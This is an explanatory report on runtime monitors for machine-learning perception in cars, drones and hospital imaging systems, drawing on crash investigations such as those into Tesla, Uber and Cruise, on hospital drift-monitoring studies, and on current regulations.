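where *m* is 1 if the monitor missed the failure and 0 if it caught it. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.0095 and a catch raises it by 0.0005, so 19 catches offset one miss. Over a long deployment, the miss rate approaches 5% however the environment changes. But the operator has to find out about every miss, and the threshold falls only after the damage. That may suit a mapping service that checks its results later, but not a vehicle whose first miss could kill someone.

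### The time budget

A correct alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still avoid the hazard. For a vehicle with speed *v*, total delay *t* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ (2a).

A car moving at 20 metres per second with half a second of delay travels 10 metres before it starts braking and another 33.3 metres while braking at 6 m/s², so it needs about 43 metres to stop. The half second has to cover everything before the brakes take hold, for example 0.1 seconds for sensing, 0.1 for the monitor, 0.1 for the decision and 0.2 for the brakes to build up pressure. If the hazard is 30 metres away, the car hits it at 12.6 metres per second.

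Waiting for more evidence uses up this budget. At ten frames a second, a monitor that requires three suspicious frames in a row instead of one adds 0.2 seconds and four metres. The environment can add much more. The same car needs 110 metres to stop on snow that allows braking at only 2 m/s², compared with 43 metres on a dry road. Halving its speed on the dry road reduces the distance to 13 metres. The drone that Farid and colleagues used takes half a second to stop and receives 20 images a second, so its predictor has to recognise a collision ten images ahead.

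The experiments by Römer and colleagues show how much accuracy an earlier alarm can cost. The last column gives the average point of detection as a share of the maximum length of a run:

| Alarm when | Threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | Constant, guaranteed | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signals are high | Varies over the run, guaranteed | 72% | 16% | 47% |
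| Both signals are high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal is high | Varies over the run, no guarantee | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last monitor is very fast because it flags almost every run, including the successful ones. For this reason, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns against judging a monitor by its detection time alone. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores from the start of a run can improve accuracy, but that this method recognises failed runs mainly because they last longer, so the alarm often comes too late to help.

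### Choosing a fallback

The easiest fallback is to discard the flagged output. This works for a map that a person will check later, but it can be the worst choice before a drone lands. If the monitor wrongly flags a box around a person, deleting the box removes that person from the drone's record of what is on the ground. The drone should therefore still treat a flagged obstacle as an obstacle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* suggests a milder response for uncertain labels, such as replacing "car" with "vehicle" when the object could also be a truck.

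Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and leaves time for another look. But a car that slows at every false alarm may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane can't fly below its stall speed. Stopping is safe for most warehouse robots, but the same survey points out that emergency braking may be dangerous on a motorway. It also warns against handing over to a person when the situation needs a fast reaction. A car at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to understand what is happening.

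A drone can stop by landing, but not over a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore have the vehicle prepare its fallback before any alarm. At every step, the planner keeps a route to a place where the vehicle is safe without its perception model, and changes the planned flight if it would leave no such route. In one simulation, the drone slowed before an unsafe strip of ground until it found a route to a landing area on the far side. A drone that looked for a landing place only after its vision failed came down on the strip.

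Test-time adaptation changes the perception model using unlabelled images from the new place. A common method adjusts some of the network's parameters so that its predictions become more confident. This can help in light fog, when most of the predicted labels are still right. But if the model labels a snow-covered car "nature" with probability 0.7, the update may raise that probability to 0.9, and a threshold that would have caught the error may then miss it. Adaptation also invalidates the conformal guarantee, because the failures used for calibration came from the old version of the model. An operator should keep the old version and compare the two on labelled images from the new place before trusting the adapted one.

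### Calling a slower model

A reasoning model can judge whether something unusual is dangerous, but its answer may come too late. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al.) splits the task between two models. A small language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored descriptions of normal operation, which takes about 0.03 seconds. If the scene is unusual, a large model decides whether to continue or which fallback to use. While the large model runs, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback.

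In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback that the large model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that began planning only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15%. The simulation assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests with 2024 models reasoning step by step, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A drone can hover for 19 seconds, but a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 380 metres in that time.

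The large model can also overrule a correct alarm. Given written descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 classified 11% of the dangerous scenes as harmless and intervened in 10% of the harmless ones.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that does the slow reasoning before the alarm. While a drone flies normally, large models look for landing places and list possible dangers, such as people or heat. Each query takes about 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone takes only 0.01 seconds to check a location against the list and 1.3 seconds to plan a path. The stored landing places may be out of date by then, and the model that suggests them sometimes chose spots near people or cars.

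The quick check depends heavily on which language model turns descriptions into numbers. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the best of three models caught 82% of the dangerous scenes with a false-alarm rate of 2%, while another caught 51% with a rate of 18%. The best model for the robot was the worst on descriptions of road scenes, so a developer would need labelled examples from the intended setting to choose a model.

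### When imprecise alarms are good enough

The fallback also determines how many false alarms a system can tolerate. Shakarian argues that developers should judge a cue as part of the whole system, and cites the written maths problems described earlier, where imprecise alarms still helped. Such alarms can also help in perception.

At the middle threshold, 90 of the 585 alarms are real. If a larger vision model corrects 80% of the wrong outputs it receives and spoils 1% of the right ones, it fixes 72 outputs and spoils about five. If the system instead replaces every flagged label with the detector's second choice, and that choice is right for 40% of the wrong outputs, it fixes 36 and spoils all 495 that were correct. Chuprov and colleagues warn that poor relabelling can lower overall performance in this way. The larger model would have to examine only about 6% of the outputs, which is practical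 for a drone if it has time to hover while it waits.

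## What monitors have caught and missed in service

Most of the catch rates given so far come from simulations, recorded data or small trials. Evidence on monitors in daily use comes mainly from crash investigations and a few hospitals' accounts of their own monitoring.

### Tesla's check for degraded cameras

Millions of Tesla cars carry a perception monitor. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the camera image has degraded and warn the driver. The driver is the fallback because Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), requires constant supervision.

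The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's FSD in reduced visibility in October 2024, after four crashes. By the time it closed the preliminary stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until "immediately before" the crash. The agency does not say how many seconds that was. NHTSA also found further crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's files. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

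Tesla started work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new way of reading the camera sensor eliminates the effect of glare. This may not help in fog or dust, which can hide a car however well the sensor measures light. Tesla did not immediately respond when Bloomberg News asked for comment in March 2026.

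The case is now an engineering analysis that NHTSA estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. The agency has doubts about both the original monitor and the updated one, and in March it did not know when Tesla had installed the update or in which cars. It is also examining six more incidents. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the site Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that the agency sent on 2 July, including one for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The agency is also looking at a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A less noticeable alert can make a monitor less useful even if the monitor detects just as much. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026.

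On the same day in July, NHTSA closed an older investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The two decisions fit the earlier argument that a missed failure usually does more harm than a needless stop, though they concern different systems and periods.

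Without radar, Tesla's monitor depends on the same cameras as FSD, so it is exposed to the shared failures described earlier.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US safety board that investigated the crash, reconstructed how the system had classified her:

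| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
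| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in good time. But whenever the system changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

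A simple consistency check on the pedestrian's label could have raised an alarm. The label changed for the third time about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 72 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the system could brake, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 52 with half a second of delay. An alarm at the third change would therefore have left enough room to stop if the car had braked in response.

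A rule to stop after three label changes is easy to choose in hindsight. The investigation does not show how often the labels of harmless objects changed three times, so we don't know how many needless stops the rule would have caused. Uber was already worried about needless braking, so when its system recognised an emergency, it withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. That second began 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking down, received an alert only when 0.2 seconds remained.

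NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when the object's label changed, and to stop delaying emergency braking. Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. This test covered only one known crash, and the software also included other improvements. Uber also said that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles an hour (11 metres per second), on a one-mile loop.

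### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

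The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds. Its camera recorded the other car hitting her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second later, the software dropped her track, and then recognised her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, but the robotaxi sped up slightly. The software sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to something unidentified in the road ahead.

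A persistence check could have raised an alarm when the track disappeared, two seconds before impact, because a pedestrian in the next lane who has just been hit by a car can't have left the scene. But tracks also disappear when people walk behind parked vans, so a monitor that stopped the car for every lost track would stop it constantly. An alarm that required both the lost track and the recorded collision would be much more specific. At 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the system had also predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of one.

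The second failure came after the impact. The software mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over 0.05 seconds after stopping, which left remote staff no time to look. Pulling over was supposed to be the safe fallback. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that it was unnecessary, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error had concealed this. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them.

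A much cruder monitor, which detected wheel slip, ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back and made a wheel spin, and the slip put the car into a degraded mode about four seconds after it had started to move again. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The monitor helped because it measured something that the failed perception system did not affect, even though it had no information about pedestrians.

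Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Koopman concludes that developers must also look for "functional insufficiencies", situations that a system can't handle even though every part works as designed. A monitor that checks only for broken components would have detected no problem in Tempe or San Francisco.

### Robotaxis in 2025

In May 2025, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software of about 1,200 vehicles after some of its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. Thin or hanging barriers are hard to detect, and they have little in common with the cars and pedestrians that dominate most driving data.

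In the other case, the cars did recognise an unusual scene. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off many traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic.

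Each request may have been reasonable on its own, but the fallback failed because many cars needed help at the same time. Suppose each of 500 cars asks for help once every ten hours on an ordinary day, and each request takes a minute. That is 50 requests an hour, which one person could just about handle. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, there are 3,000 requests an hour, enough to occupy 50 people. An operator who staffs remote support for the average request rate will therefore have too few people when the environment changes for the whole fleet.

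### Drift alarms in hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of drift monitoring. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took before and after the disease arrived. A classifier checked the images for 14 kinds of abnormality. A two-sample test compared the images' features and the classifier's outputs with those from an earlier period.

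The classifier's AUROC hardly changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the two-sample test detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the wave, though with a delay. If failure means a wrong output, these alarms look mostly false. Kore and colleagues see them as a reason to re-evaluate the model, which is sensible, because a steady average over 14 established findings can't show whether a classifier is useful for a new disease. When they simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings were more likely to reveal the shift.

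The test also needed many images. With 4,000 images in each group, it detected a 40% increase in the proportion of male patients. With 500, it detected none of the increases tested. A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

A drift alarm may not mean that a model's predictions have changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered a chest X-ray classifier's internal features in ways that, by construction, left its outputs unchanged. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs in none. When they altered the images instead, for example with blur or noise, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best indicated how much the errors in the classifier's probabilities had grown,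 but a feature-based signal best indicated the loss of AUROC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of harm matters. Both classifiers in the study were also less accurate on these images than the study's minimum standard.

Operators can learn a lot from simpler measurements. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites in London without letting its results affect patients. They had set its thresholds using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the system was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

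Counting the system's recommendations requires no diagnoses, and the count revealed the problem quickly. The system still ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the earlier data and the new deployment, so only the threshold needed to change. After the adjustment, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, though the second was still about twice the human rate.

Recommendation rates can't show whether the system has begun to miss cancers. The deployment covered 9,266 women and found 73 cancers, so if the system's catch rate had fallen by ten percentage points, it would have missed only about seven more. Kelly and colleagues also report that the patients varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

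The Mayo Clinic in the United States has monitored its algorithms for longer. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms there that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly counts showed that two of them had stopped receiving images. In one case, someone had changed the text label used to send scans to the algorithm.

Another problem took much longer to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024. Staff reported the failures one by one, and each looked unique. The pattern became clear only in the annual review: most of the failures involved large images with thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. The clinic now sends such scans to a specialist instead of the algorithm, using the same kind of input check that Dario and colleagues used on the runway detector. This also saves time,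 because the algorithm often ran for over an hour on these scans before failing, while a specialist typically needed 44 minutes to outline the arteries by hand.

In all these cases, the algorithm had produced no output, which software can easily detect. When an algorithm finishes but marks the wrong region, the clinic depends on a person to notice. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, want to automate this check with a group of models that review a commercial product's findings on each brain scan. They tested it on 2,919 scans. They also note that hospitals commonly do not monitor radiology AI once it is in use. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive.

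### What rules and standards require

Current rules mostly require a process for monitoring, and none of the four below sets a minimum catch rate for a perception monitor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any fault, as in the Cruise crash. Manufacturers that follow it are expected to look for these hazards before release and keep watching for them in the field. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles and includes measures for systems in operation. It is a publicly available specification, a step short of a full international standard. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

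European aviation guidance comes closer to describing a perception monitor. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to build systems that check whether inputs stay within the conditions for which performance is assured and whether outputs stay within their performance limits. The systems should report both results to the user. The paper is not legally binding. In November 2025, the agency put more formal specifications out for consultation.

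The EU AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them. These duties cover many medical devices but do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves mainly to existing vehicle and aviation law. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so providers have to check which date now applies to their product.

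A company could comply with a rule that requires monitoring by counting outputs once a week, which would not have helped in any of the three road cases above. Whether such a rule improves safety therefore depends on what regulators accept as adequate monitoring.

### What the public record leaves out

Crash reports include a monitor's misses but not its catches, because a driver who takes over in time has no crash to report. We therefore can't calculate the catch rate of Tesla's monitor from nine crashes in which it warned too late or not at all. If it had also given timely warnings in 90 similar situations, its catch rate would be 91%. With only one timely warning, the rate would be 10%. Nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

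The list of misses may be incomplete too. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from searching consistently for crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. Investigators also depend on what companies tell them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning, as Cruise later recounted.

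Past crashes are also a poor warning of future ones. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Only two involved a test car hitting something, and in one of those the human operator was steering. Uber would have learned more about its perception system from a list of near misses, or of objects whose labels kept changing, than from these crashes.

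Hospitals can collect better evidence because a person can check an image again later, but this becomes harder if radiologists stop reading the X-rays that software has declared normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that the usual audits would then no longer happen, and that hospitals can't rely on reports of harm because people rarely file them for medical devices. It suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. If they found no software mistakes in 300 of them, the formula given earlier would put the error rate among X-rays declared normal below about 1%. A vehicle operator could do the same with random stretches of driving in which the monitor raised no alarm, and publish the result along with the number of alarms.
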